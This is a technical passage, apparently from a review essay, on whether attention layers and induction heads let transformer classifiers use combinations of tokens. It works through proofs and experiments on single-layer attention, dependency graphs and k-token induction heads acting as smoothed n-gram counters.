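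Wu and colleagues also prepared the reviews in a way that limits what we can learn about combinations of words. They removed punctuation and stop-words (very common words such as "the"), reduced words to their stems and dropped tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times. Standard English stop-word lists often include "not" and "very". If theirs did, the model received "not good" as "good", and adding layers could not have recovered the difference.

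### How weak a signal one layer can find

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) model each token as a noisy vector with no fixed identity. A negative example consists of $L$ tokens of random noise. In a positive example, $R$ of the $L$ tokens, in unpredictable places, also contain a faint fixed signal of strength $\theta$. They compare the task to looking for a lesion in a scan, where each token is a patch of the image.

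Suppose a classifier simply averages all the tokens. The signal in the average has strength $\theta R/L$, while the noise along the same direction has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{L}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\theta R}{\sqrt{L}}$$

If $R$ stays fixed, the signal strength must grow faster than $\sqrt{L}$ for the error to disappear as the texts get longer. If the signal strength grows more slowly than $\sqrt{L}$, the classifier can do no better than always guessing the more common label. A linear classifier that reads all the tokens as one long vector has the same problem, because the signal's position changes from text to text.

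An attention head can look for the signal before averaging. Barnfield and colleagues proved that its lowest possible error then tends to zero if $\theta$ stays above $\sqrt{2\log L}$ by some fixed proportion. That threshold is roughly the size of the largest of $L$ random noise values, so a stronger signal stands out from all the noise. For 10,000 tokens, $\sqrt{L}$ is 100, but $\sqrt{2\log L}$ is about 4.3.

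The softmax is essential here because it can give one token far more weight than all the others combined. Barnfield and colleagues also tried replacing it with a function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. With that function, no token can outweigh thousands of noisy ones, and the advantage over simple averaging disappears.

Those results concern the best possible settings, but training can find useful ones in two gradient steps. Barnfield and colleagues start with the query vector (which plays the role of $p$) and the output vector both at zero. The first step gives the output vector a slight resemblance to the signal but leaves the query at zero. Because of that resemblance, the second step turns the query towards the signal. With enough training examples relative to the size of the embeddings, the query lines up almost perfectly with the signal,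 and simulations with 1,000-number embeddings matched the theory closely. But if the step sizes are badly chosen, the query can point away from the signal, so the head attends to the wrong tokens.

Together with the proofs of Wu and colleagues, these results show that one attention layer can be very good at finding the tokens that matter. Neither model can form an induction head, and the results are relevant to the conjecture only as a starting point for its fourth claim, since single-token statistics are tuple statistics with $k = 1$.

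### Four reviews that one layer cannot label

In November 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced their work with an unfavourable IMDB review that contains the words "terrific", "funny", "better", "boring" and "painful", and the phrase "no fun". A model that scores words one at a time could still classify this review correctly by giving enough weight to "boring" and "painful", but for some sets of reviews, no choice of weights classifies them all correctly.

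Suppose the training data consists of two favourable reviews, "very good" and "not bad", and two unfavourable ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so every word has a signed frequency of 0 and the first training step barely moves the embeddings.

More training cannot solve the problem, and neither can larger embeddings. The denominator in the model's formula is always positive, so the sign of the score is the sign of the numerator. For a two-word review, the numerator is $u(\text{first})+u(\text{second})$, where

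$$u(s)=e^{\,p\cdot E_s}\,(v\cdot E_s)$$

To label all four reviews correctly, the model would need

$$u(\text{very})+u(\text{good})>0,\qquad u(\text{not})+u(\text{bad})>0$$

$$u(\text{very})+u(\text{bad})<0,\qquad u(\text{not})+u(\text{good})<0$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the sum of all four $u$ values must be positive, but adding the last two shows that it must be negative. The four conditions can't all hold, so the model must get at least one review wrong.

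The same argument covers the attention classifier of Barnfield and colleagues. This classifier adds a constant $b$ to its output, but that only changes each token's contribution to the numerator from $e^{\text{score}}\times\text{value}$ to $e^{\text{score}}\times(\text{value}+b)$. Softmax attention helps such a model ignore noise, but its decision still depends on a weighted sum with one term per token.

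A vote like this can compute some labels that depend on two words. If a review counts as positive only when it contains both "slow" and "beautiful", a model can give each word one point and require more than one and a half, provided neither is repeated. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and Kailkhura, 2024) proves that training a shallow transformer to recognise when two particular words occur together brings the loss close to its minimum. Since a vote can be enough for such a task, success doesn't show that the transformer has learned the statistics of pairs. The four reviews are a harder test because "good" counts in favour after "very" and against after "not".

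Even so, they don't require a second attention layer. "Very" and "good" can be given the number 1, and "not" and "bad" the number −1. Adding the two numbers in each review, taking the absolute value and subtracting 1 then gives 1 for the two favourable reviews and −1 for the two unfavourable ones. A feed-forward part placed after the attention head could do this. The model of Wu and colleagues fails partly because it has no feed-forward part, which is a standard component of a transformer.

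Training can find solutions of this kind, but it may find them late. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, trained networks that add up the embeddings of the input tokens and then apply a non-linear function. In one task, the network received two numbers and had to output their sum plus 1, modulo a fixed $N$. One number alone leaves every answer equally likely, so single tokens are as uninformative as in the four reviews. Early in training, the embeddings of all the numbers pointed in nearly the same direction and the network failed at the task. Later the embeddings formed a ring, and their arrangement matched the statistics of pairs of numbers with their answers.

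With ordinary addition, one number does give a clue, since larger numbers tend to have larger sums. The embeddings quickly became ordered by the size of their numbers, and a pattern separating odd from even numbers appeared later. Yao and colleagues explain the order of learning using the gradient. The part of the gradient that reflects a token's own relation to the label is not multiplied by any other embedding, while the part that reflects pairs is multiplied by one, the part that reflects triples by two, and so on. If training starts with very small embeddings, each extra factor makes the contribution much smaller until the embeddings grow.

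This supports the idea behind the conjecture's fourth claim, that a network can go beyond the statistics of single tokens to those of combinations. But the network in this experiment had no attention layer, so it had no induction heads. The experiment also suggests that the claim could be hard to test in practice, because a classifier examined too early in training could look as though it only counts single tokens.

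### The conjecture and the experiment behind it

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the dependencies between tokens, which they expect to be crucial for understanding a text. The conjecture is that induction heads in the earlier layers handle these dependencies, while the later layers "perform classification based on the empirical statistics of the resulting k-tuples". Wu and colleagues left the conjecture out of their November 2025 slides.

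The four reviews show what these statistics could look like. If we treat each pair of words in the training set as a single unit, "very good" and "not bad" each have a signed frequency of 1/4, and "very bad" and "not good" each have −1/4. Everything Wu and colleagues proved about decisive tokens could in principle apply to these pairs if an earlier layer supplied them. The conjecture does not explain how an induction head would supply them.

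Their stated reason for the conjecture is an experiment with two attention layers, which they took as a sign that the one-layer results hold more generally. The first layer of this model changes the matrix of embeddings $E_X$, which has one row per token, into

$$E'_X=\text{LayerNorm}\bigl(\text{softmax}(E_XE_X^{\top})\,E_X+E_X\bigr)$$

LayerNorm shifts and rescales the numbers in each row to a standard average and spread. The cls token then reads $E'_X$ as it read the embeddings in the one-layer model. On both the IMDB and Yelp reviews, the loss at the end of training was around 0.00001, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.999% for the correct label. With one layer, the loss was around 0.1, which corresponds to about 90%. The plots of embeddings against the words' leanings looked very similar to those from the one-layer model.

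That similarity is evidence that embeddings in a slightly deeper model still reflect the statistics of single tokens, but not evidence for what the conjecture adds about dependencies and tuples. This model could not have formed the circuit the conjecture describes. Its first layer uses the embeddings themselves as queries, keys and values, so the attention score between "not" and "dull" is the dot product of their embeddings, whichever comes first and however far apart they are. Without position information, the model must give "good, not dull" and "dull, not good" the same score, and no head can pick out the preceding token, which rules out both previous-token heads and induction heads.

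The much lower loss needs another explanation, and the simplest is that the two-layer model can fit its training data more closely. The one-layer model uses only two numbers per token, so with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens it would have 10,000 numbers to fit up to 50,000 reviews. The two-layer model also uses the dot products between tokens. A vocabulary of that size has about 12.5 million pairs of tokens, and embeddings with 2,048 entries leave the model a lot of freedom in setting their dot products. It could use this freedom to memorize odd combinations of words that identify particular reviews. Wu and colleagues trained for up to 500 passes through the data, with almost no penalty on large weights, but they report no accuracy on unseen reviews, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new text.

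The first layer may still have learned something useful about combinations, because this kind of model can label the four reviews correctly. Suppose the four embeddings are perpendicular, each with squared length log 3. In the first layer, each word then gives 3/4 of its attention to itself and 1/4 to the other word. After the model adds the original embedding back, each word's vector is 7/8 itself and 1/8 the other word, apart from scale. Let the values that $v$ reads from the words be 1 for "very", 7 for "not", −4 for "good" and −0.5 for "bad". Let the cls token give nearly all its attention to whichever of the review's words comes first in this list: "bad", "very", "good", "not".

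| Review | Word selected | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | very | 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × (−4) | 0.38 |
| not bad | bad | 7/8 × (−0.5) + 1/8 × 7 | 0.44 |
| very bad | bad | 7/8 × (−0.5) + 1/8 × 1 | −0.31 |
| not good | good | 7/8 × (−4) + 1/8 × 7 | −2.63 |

All four signs are correct. The first layer has mixed the words without recording their order, which is enough because no two of these reviews contain the same words.

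### Adding a previous-token head

A previous-token head also gives the classifier information about word order. If such a head acts before the cls token attends, the vector for "good" in "very good" also records the preceding "very". One of these words can then determine how much the cls token attends to that vector, and the other can determine what it reads from it.

The weights in the table are the exponentials of the attention scores, before the softmax divides them by their total. The first position always has weight 1, and its value is −2 for "very" and +2 for "not". At the second position, the weight depends on the word there (3 for "good", 1 for "bad"), and the value depends on the preceding word (+1 after "very", −1 after "not").

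| Review | First position: weight × value | Second position: weight × value | Sum of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 1 × (−2) | 3 × 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| not bad | 1 × 2 | 1 × (−1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| very bad | 1 × (−2) | 1 × 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| not good | 1 × 2 | 3 × (−1) | 4 | −0.25 |

Again the model labels all four correctly, because "good" changes the softmax weight, "very" changes the value, and the model multiplies the two. If the cls token gave both positions the same attention, its output would be a sum of separate contributions from "very" and "good", and the earlier contradiction would return even though the two words were recorded side by side. A feed-forward part could also combine the two words. So researchers who find that an early layer has stored pairs of tokens still need to check that a later layer uses them as pairs.

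The solution doesn't need an induction head either, because no word occurs twice in any of the four reviews. The conjecture's fourth claim could therefore be true of a classifier even if the first claim is false of it. The example is also a weak test of the second claim, because the model that only mixes words passes it too. Reviews such as "good, not dull" and "dull, not good" would distinguish the two models, because only the one with a previous-token head can score them differently.

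## Can a first attention layer learn which tokens depend on which?

The previous-token head that labelled the four reviews had preset weights. Nichani and colleagues proved that training can produce such a head, as well as heads that attend from each token to whichever earlier token it depends on. This supports the idea that early layers learn dependencies, but the model in the proof predicts the next token rather than classifying text.

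### A fixed graph with changing probabilities

In their task, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token sets the probabilities for its own. The resulting dependency graph is the same for every sequence, and the model never sees it. The transition probabilities change from one sequence to the next. They form a matrix $\pi$, in which $\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that a child has token $s'$ if its parent has token $s$. Nichani and colleagues generate a sequence of $T$ tokens in three steps:

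1. Draw a new $\pi$ at random.
2. Fill positions 1 to $T-1$ in order. If a position has a parent, draw its token from $\pi$ given the parent's token. If it has none, draw from $\mu$, the long-run frequencies of the tokens under $\pi$.
3. Draw the last token evenly from the whole vocabulary, and then draw the target from $\pi$ given the last token.

The model has to predict the target. It can't memorize $\pi$, because the next sequence will have a different one. It has to estimate the probabilities from the parents and children in the current sequence:

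$$\hat\pi(s'\mid s)=\frac{\text{number of children with token } s' \text{ whose parent has token } s}{\text{number of children whose parent has token } s}$$

To count these pairs, the model needs to know which positions are parents of which.

### How two layers do the counting

This example adds a sixth token with no parent to the five-token graph from the first section and uses the sequence *b a a b b a*. The model has to predict what comes after the final *a*.

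In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and stores the parent's token alongside its own. This attention depends only on position. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to every position whose stored parent token matches its own token.

| Position | Token | Parent | Stored by the first layer | Second-layer attention from position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | none | b | 0 |
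| 2 | a | 1 | b | 0 |
| 3 | a | 1 | b | 0 |
| 4 | b | 2 | a | 1/2 |
| 5 | b | 3 | a | 1/2 |
| 6 | a | none | half a, half b | 0 |

Both children of an *a* are *b*, so the model predicts *b* with probability 1. An ordinary induction head would attend to the tokens directly after an earlier *a*, which are *a* and *b*, and give *b* a probability of 1/2. Positions without a parent attend evenly to themselves and all earlier positions, so position 6 stores a mixture. A mixture matches less well than a pure *a*, so a sharp softmax gives it almost no weight.

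The standard induction circuit is the special case of this construction in which every token depends on the one just before it. The first-layer head is then a previous-token head, and the second-layer head is an ordinary induction head. Another special case is a list of alternating inputs and outputs. Each output depends on the input before it and the inputs depend on nothing, so the first layer only needs to attend to the previous token from every second position.

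In all these cases, the first-layer head records the dependencies, and the induction head uses that record to predict. Under the conjecture, the induction heads learn the dependencies, so the result fits only if "induction heads" means the whole circuit, including the first-layer head.

### What the trained models learned

Nichani and colleagues first checked whether training finds this solution. They used a "disentangled" transformer, which stores each head's output in new entries of the residual stream instead of adding it to the existing ones. This makes the weights easier to read. They also proved that any attention-only transformer has an equivalent disentangled transformer with the same number of layers and heads.

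The models had one attention head per layer, and all their weights started at zero. They were trained on sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten. Only three blocks of weights grew large, whether the graph was a chain, a list of pairs or random. One held the first layer's scores between positions and came to match the graph. The second matched the current token with the stored parent tokens, and the third copied the result to the output.

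In a test with 20 random graphs and a vocabulary of three, the first layer placed an average of 83.7% of its attention on the true parent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points across graphs. In a standard transformer with feed-forward layers, the first layer's attention pattern also came close to matching the graph, but in the random graph, positions without a parent seemed to attend to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly.

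### The theorem and its assumptions

The proof covers a smaller model in which training changes only two matrices. $A^{(1)}$ holds the first layer's attention scores between positions, and $A^{(2)}$ the second layer's scores between the current token and the stored parent tokens. Nichani and colleagues set everything else by hand, including the output weights. $A^{(1)}$ starts at zero, so the first layer attends evenly at first. $A^{(2)}$ starts as the identity matrix times a tiny number $\beta_0$, which gives the second layer a slight preference for matching tokens.

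Training has two stages. Gradient descent first changes only $A^{(1)}$, and then only $A^{(2)}$. The gradients are exact averages over all possible sequences, as if there were unlimited data. Theorem 1 states that, with suitable step sizes and training times, the final model satisfies

$$\text{attention from } i \text{ to its parent}\;\ge\;1-O\!\left(\tfrac1T\right),\qquad L-L^*\;\le\; C\,\frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}}$$

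Here $L$ is the model's loss and $L^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows $\pi$. The constant $c$ is fixed, while $C$ depends on $\gamma$ (explained below) and the vocabulary size $S$. The effective length $T_{\text{eff}}$ is $T$ divided by the largest number of childless positions in any one tree of the graph. A chain has only one childless position, so its effective length is $T$. If every token depended on the first, the effective length would be about 1 however long the sequence, because the sequence would show only what follows one particular token.

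The theorem needs $T_{\text{eff}}$ to be large enough compared with $S$ and $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a positive number that appears in several assumptions:

- Each position has at most one parent, and at least a share $\gamma$ of positions have one.
- Every transition has a probability above $\gamma/S$.
- The parent's token makes a noticeable difference to the child's probabilities. Formally, the squared distances between the rows of $\pi$ and $\mu$ add up to at least $\gamma^2/S$.
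- Renaming the tokens does not change how likely each $\pi$ is, and the average of $\pi$ over all sequences gives every transition a probability of $1/S$.

The last assumption means that no token has a lasting tendency to follow another, so the model can learn about transitions only from the current sequence. Language does have such tendencies. In almost any collection of reviews, "very" comes before "good" more often than before "the", and a model can learn that once and reuse it.

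A second theorem shows that the trained model also works for transition matrices unlike those in training, provided every transition has a probability of at least $\gamma/S$. The model has therefore learned the graph and a method of counting rather than particular transition probabilities.

### Why the true parent wins

At the start of training, the second layer attends almost evenly to all positions, so the model predicts each token with roughly its frequency in the sequence. Suppose the first layer now attends slightly more from position $i$ to position $j$. Whenever the last token of the sequence equals $s_j$, the second layer attends a little more to position $i$, which makes $s_i$ a more likely prediction. This is a good change if $s_i$ really is more probable after $s_j$ than it is in general. The average benefit is

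$$g_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi(s_i\mid s_j)}{\mu(s_i)}\right]-1$$

where the average is over transition matrices and sequences. If $p_{ij}$ is the current attention from $i$ to $j$, gradient descent changes the score for $j$ approximately in proportion to

$$\beta_0\,p_{ij}\Bigl(g_{ij}-\sum_k p_{ik}\,g_{ik}\Bigr)$$

Positions with an above-average $g$ gain attention and the others lose it.

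When $j$ is the parent of $i$, $g_{ij}$ is exactly the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, averaged over $\pi$. For two random quantities $Y$ and $Z$, this is

$$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z)=\sum_{y,z}\frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)\,P(z)}-1$$

It is zero if $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, and it grows as they become more closely related. The two formulas agree because the probability of seeing $s$ at the parent and $s'$ at the child is $\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)$.

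For any other earlier position, $g_{ij}$ is not itself a mutual information, because it still uses the transition probabilities from parent to child. Nichani and colleagues show that it is at most the average of two:

$$g_{ij}\le \tfrac12 I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_{\text{parent}})+\tfrac12 I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_j)$$

By the data processing inequality, if $X$ is related to $Z$ only through $Y$, then $X$ cannot contain more information about $Z$ than $Y$ does. All the arrows in the graph point forwards, so an earlier token can be related to $s_i$ only through the parent of $i$. Its mutual information $I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_j)$ is therefore no larger than the parent's. Under the theorem's assumptions it is strictly smaller, and the parent's $g$ exceeds every other token's by at least $\gamma^3/(2S)$, so the parent's score grows fastest until the parent receives almost all the attention. If a position has no parent,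 $g_{ij}$ is zero for every earlier $j$, and the position's attention stays roughly even.

A chain with two possible tokens shows how close the contest can be. Suppose each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Both tokens are equally common, so the ratio $\pi/\mu$ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a repeat and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a change. The parent's entry is

$$0.9\times1.8+0.1\times0.2-1=0.64$$

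A token equals its grandparent if there were two repeats or two changes, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The grandparent's entry is

$$0.82\times1.8+0.18\times0.2-1=0.512$$

The parent's entry is larger than the grandparent's, but the causal mask also allows a position to attend to itself. A token always equals itself, so that entry is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which is larger than the parent's. If every sequence came from this chain, the first layer would start by increasing its attention to the current token.

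The assumption about the average of $\pi$ prevents this. The assumption holds, for example, if half the sequences come from a chain that repeats with probability 0.9 and half from one that repeats with probability 0.1.

| Position attended to | $g$ if tokens repeat with probability 0.9 | $g$ if tokens repeat with probability 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Parent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
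| Grandparent | 0.512 | −0.512 | 0 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The parent is equally informative in both chains, since a token that nearly always differs from its parent is as predictable as one that nearly always repeats it. A token also equals its grandparent 82% of the time in both. But a repeat has a ratio of only 0.2 in the second chain, so attending to the grandparent hurts there as much as it helps in the first. In the second chain, the next-best token to attend to after the parent is the great-grandparent, at 0.41.

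In the second stage of training, the first layer already attends to the parents, and gradient descent strengthens the second layer's preference for matching tokens until its strength is about the logarithm of the effective length. By then the second layer attends mainly to the children of tokens that match the last one, and its average is close to the true transition probabilities.

### Which part of the circuit forms first

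The proof trains the first layer before the second, but models whose layers are trained together may learn in a different order. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated text using the frequencies of letter pairs in Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters in each sequence were always followed by particular characters, chosen anew for that sequence. A model could predict the characters after triggers only by looking at what had followed the same trigger earlier. From the second occurrence of a trigger onwards, a two-layer transformer predicted them correctly more than 99% of the time if the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% of the time if they varied. A one-layer transformer was right about 55% of the time.

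To track learning, Bietti and colleagues froze most of a simplified two-layer model and trained three matrices. The induction head's output matrix improved first. Their experiments suggest that the second layer's matching came next, followed by the first layer's attention to the previous token. While they kept the output matrix frozen for the first 300 steps, the other two matrices did not improve. They also proved, for an idealised version, that one gradient step on each matrix in this order is enough to form the circuit.

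This order is the reverse of the one in the proof by Nichani and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Their model starts with finished output weights and a slight preference for matching tokens in the second layer. The first layer's gradient is proportional to that preference, $\beta_0$, so it would vanish without it. In both cases, the first layer learns dependencies only once the later parts of the model can make some use of them. A classifier's early layers would also need such a gradient from the later layers.

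The induction head responded to any repeated character when the triggers varied, but only to the triggers themselves when they were fixed. A head trained with fixed triggers could fail the usual test on random tokens and still do induction on the triggers in its training data.

Bietti and colleagues also found that their model learned the ordinary letter-pair frequencies, which were the same in every sequence, before it developed the induction head. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar progression for the version of the task where the graph is a chain. According to Nichani and colleagues, its theory covers two gradient steps for chains with two states. In its experiments, transformers learning longer patterns predicted first from the counts of single tokens, then of pairs, and so on.

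A sentiment classifier may be less likely to learn which tokens depend on which, because once it does well using single words, the training signal to learn anything more is weak.

### Tokens with several parents

In a phrase such as "not very good", the last word depends on both of the others. Nichani and colleagues extended their task to graphs in which each token has $k$ parents, and showed that a two-layer transformer with $k$ heads in the first layer can solve it. Each head copies one parent, and the second layer attends to positions where all $k$ copied tokens match.

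They trained models on three such graphs. In one, each token depended on the previous two tokens, and in another on the previous three. In the third, each token depended on the previous token and on one about halfway back to the start of the sequence. On all three graphs, each first-layer head learned one parent per position. The heads had to start with small random differences, because identical heads would receive identical gradients and stay identical. The theorem doesn't cover tokens with several parents, so the evidence for that case comes only from experiments.

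Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied how heads learn to attend to different tokens. In their main experiment, they trained a single-layer model with three heads on sequences where the next token depended on the previous 12 tokens, in three groups of four of unequal importance. After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each attended to a different group. If the attention weights all started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only the most important group.

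The amount of data also affected what the model learned. With 600 training sequences, it gave little attention to the third group, even though it had begun to fit random noise. Yüksel and colleagues explain the stages mathematically for a simplified regression task. The results suggest that a classifier trained on few examples could miss a real but minor dependency, so finding only one pattern in its attention heads would not show that the architecture can't learn more.

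These heads do not necessarily combine tokens. In this task, each group adds its own contribution to the score of every possible next token before the softmax, so a token in one group affects these scores in the same way whatever the other groups contain. In the four reviews, by contrast, the effect of "good" depends on the other words. A model can therefore give every relevant position its own head and still only add up evidence from single tokens.

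### When the graph changes with the context

In all these tasks, a position has the same parents in every sequence. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) instead keep the transition probabilities fixed and vary the lag, the distance from a token to its parent, from one sequence to the next. If the possible lags are 1, 2 and 3, the model must infer from the sequence so far which one applies.

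D'Angelo and colleagues describe a three-layer transformer circuit that does this, which they call a selective induction head. The first layer compares each token with the candidates 1, 2 and 3 places back and gives more attention to those that make it more probable. Suppose again that a token repeats its parent with probability 0.9, and that it equals the token two places back but differs from the other two. Lag 2 then gets a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.82, and the others get 0.09 each. The second layer collects these scores from the whole sequence. The third layer uses the lag with the highest average score and attends to the token that would be the next token's parent at that lag. The output weights then apply the known transition probabilities.

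Trained three-layer transformers did about as well as choosing the most probable lag directly, and their attention patterns resembled the construction. Two-layer transformers with one or three heads per layer could not solve the task, and adding more than three layers did not improve performance. The method relies on the true lag having the highest average score in the long run. D'Angelo and colleagues proved this only for special cases, such as a choice between two lags, and tested the general claim experimentally.

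A single lag still applies to the whole sequence. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the lag between a token and its parent vary by position. Each prompt contains $L$ example sequences with the same hidden graph, followed by a new sequence to predict. The graph changes from prompt to prompt, but the transition probabilities again stay fixed.

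The ideal solution is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each candidate parent by its probability given the examples. If $x_h^l$ is the token at position $h$ of example $l$, and every earlier position is equally likely to be the parent beforehand, then

$$P(\text{parent of } h \text{ is } h')=\frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_{l}\log\pi(x_h^l\mid x_{h'}^l)\bigr)}{\sum_{h''<h}\exp\bigl(\sum_{l}\log\pi(x_h^l\mid x_{h''}^l)\bigr)}$$

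This is a softmax, which an attention head already computes. With three examples and the same 0.9 chance of repeating, a candidate that matches the child in all three gets $0.9^3=0.729$. One that matches in only one example gets $0.9\times0.1\times0.1=0.009$. If these are the only two candidates, the first has a probability of about 99%.

Wei and colleagues proved that two layers can do this calculation. In the first layer, each head copies the token at the same position in one of the examples, so every position in the new sequence has a list of earlier tokens. The second layer compares these lists and attends to the probable parent. In trained models, the second layer attended to the true parents, and its weights were close to $\log\pi$, apart from shifts that do not affect the attention. Models with feed-forward parts learned similar attention patterns.

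They add that a modified version of this construction could also solve the variable-lag task with only two layers. The two-layer models may have failed at that task because training does not always find a solution that exists. They may also have had too few heads, since the construction uses one first-layer head per example and these models had at most three heads in a layer.

In both of these tasks, the first layer only computes evidence about which token depends on which, and the last attention layer selects the parent. So when dependencies vary from text to text, a model may not split neatly into early layers that find them and later layers that use them.

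### From positions to reviews

Dependencies in a review follow words and grammar more than fixed positions. The word "not" is one place before "dull" in "not dull" but three places before it in "not at all dull". If "dull" is at the same position in both cases, a first-layer head whose attention depends only on position cannot attend from "dull" to "not" in both. Selective heads could switch between distances, but in the experiments one distance applied to the whole sequence. Bayesian averaging requires several texts with the same layout, which ordinary reviews don't provide.

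The causal mask also makes the problem easier by preventing the first layer from attending to a token's child. In the two-token chain, the child has the same entry as the parent, 0.64, because the relation between neighbours is the same in both directions. Without the mask, as in a BERT-style classifier, this gradient would not favour the parent over the child. The layer could still learn which tokens are neighbours, but it would need another signal to learn their order.

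The training target matters most. In the proof, the target comes from the same transition probabilities as the rest of the sequence, so finding parents directly improves the prediction. A sentiment label has no built-in connection to the dependency graph. If single words determine the label, recording each word's parent does not reduce the loss, and the mutual-information argument gives no reason to expect the first layer to do it. If the label depends on pairs, as in the four reviews, there may be a useful gradient, but it would favour the pairs that help predict the label, which may not be those with the highest mutual information.

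## How do transformers build combinations of k tokens and count them?

The two-layer circuit that Nichani and colleagues described for tokens with k parents can match combinations of k consecutive tokens. Its first-layer heads copy the tokens from 1 to k places back, so each position holds the k tokens before it. The second-layer head attends to the positions where these match the last k tokens of the text, and copies the tokens at those positions. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, call this a kth-order induction head. An ordinary induction head is the case where k is 1.

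If the head attends only to exact matches, its output is a count:

$$\hat P(s)=\frac{\text{number of times } s \text{ followed the last } k \text{ tokens}}{\text{number of times anything followed them}}$$

But long combinations rarely repeat within one text. If the last k tokens have not occurred before, both numbers are zero. If they have occurred only once, the formula gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed them.

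### Partial matches and smoothing

A real attention head is less strict, because the softmax gives every position some weight. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what the two-layer circuit computes in that case. For a text of $T$ tokens, the head at the last position attends to position $j$ in proportion to

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_{r=1}^{k}\beta_r\,\mathbf 1[x_{j-r}=x_{T-r+1}]\Bigr)$$

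The bracket is 1 if the token $r$ places before position $j$ equals the $r$th token from the end of the text, and 0 otherwise. The match weight $\beta_r$ sets how much this match counts. If k is 2 and both match weights are 1, a position where both tokens match has weight $e^2$, or about 7.4. A position where one token matches has weight $e$, or about 2.7, and a position with no match has weight 1.

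Suppose a review so far reads "very good film, not good plot, very good", and the model has to predict the next word.

| Word copied | Two words before it | Words that match "very good" | Weight | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | very good | 2 | 7.4 | 52% |
| not | good film | 0 | 1 | 7% |
| good | film not | 0 | 1 | 7% |
| plot | not good | 1 | 2.7 | 19% |
| very | good plot | 0 | 1 | 7% |
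| good | plot very | 0 | 1 | 7% |

A strict count of pairs would give "film" a probability of 100%, because "very good" has occurred only once before. This head gives "film" 52% and "plot" 19%, because "plot" also followed "good". If both match weights were 5, "film" would get more than 99%, and the head's prediction approaches the strict count as the weights grow.

Classical n-gram models, which predict a word by counting short sequences, had the same problem with rare combinations, and smoothing was the solution. In Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the prediction is a weighted average of counts: what followed the last two words, what followed the last word, and how common each word is overall. The attention head computes a similar average. With $\gamma=e-1$, or about 1.7, a full match has weight $1+2\gamma+\gamma^2$ and a half match has weight $1+\gamma$. Every position therefore contributes 1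 to the overall word count, $\gamma$ for each single word that matches, and $\gamma^2$ if the pair matches. In the example, about 21% of the prediction comes from the pair, 37% from single matching words, and the rest from overall frequency.

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing uses fixed proportions, but the head's proportions depend on how many matches the text contains. If "very good" had not occurred earlier, the pair would contribute nothing and the result would depend only on the other counts. Unlike Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the head also counts matches with gaps, so "very dull" is a half match for "very good".

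A start-of-text marker allows another kind of smoothing. The head can give the marker a fixed share of its attention weight and copy a uniform distribution over the vocabulary from it, which works like adding a small constant to every count.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which each token depended on the previous two. In one task, pairs that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, so an earlier pair that matched only the last token still helped predict the next one. A hand-built circuit in which only the two match weights were trained predicted as well as transformers with all their weights trained, and all of them predicted better than the method of adding a constant. The trained heads gave more weight to a match on the more recent token than to a match on the older one.

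Half matches can weaken the correct prediction. Suppose a prompt contained the four labelled reviews from the one-layer example and then "very good" again. With match weights of 1, the two half matches would contribute 5.4 towards the wrong label, while the right label would receive 8.4. The head would still favour the right label, but by much less than with strict matching. Evidence from single tokens can therefore make up much of a k-token induction head's output, so the output is not necessarily a statistic of k-tuples alone.

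### Trading heads for layers

When the first layer uses one head for each distance, longer combinations need more heads. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that extra layers can replace these extra heads. In a transformer with only attention layers and one head in each, the first layer can combine every token with the one before it. The second can combine this pair with the pair two places back, and the third can combine two groups of four. After three layers, each position combines eight tokens, which is enough for a fourth layer to match combinations of seven. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of k.

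A single head can also collect all k tokens at once and preserve their order if it weights them unequally. An even average is the same for "not good" and "good not". But if the older word gets twice the weight of the newer one, "not good" becomes two-thirds "not" and one-third "good", while "good not" becomes the reverse. Doubling the weight at each step back gives every combination of k tokens its own mixture, for the same reason that every whole number has its own binary form.

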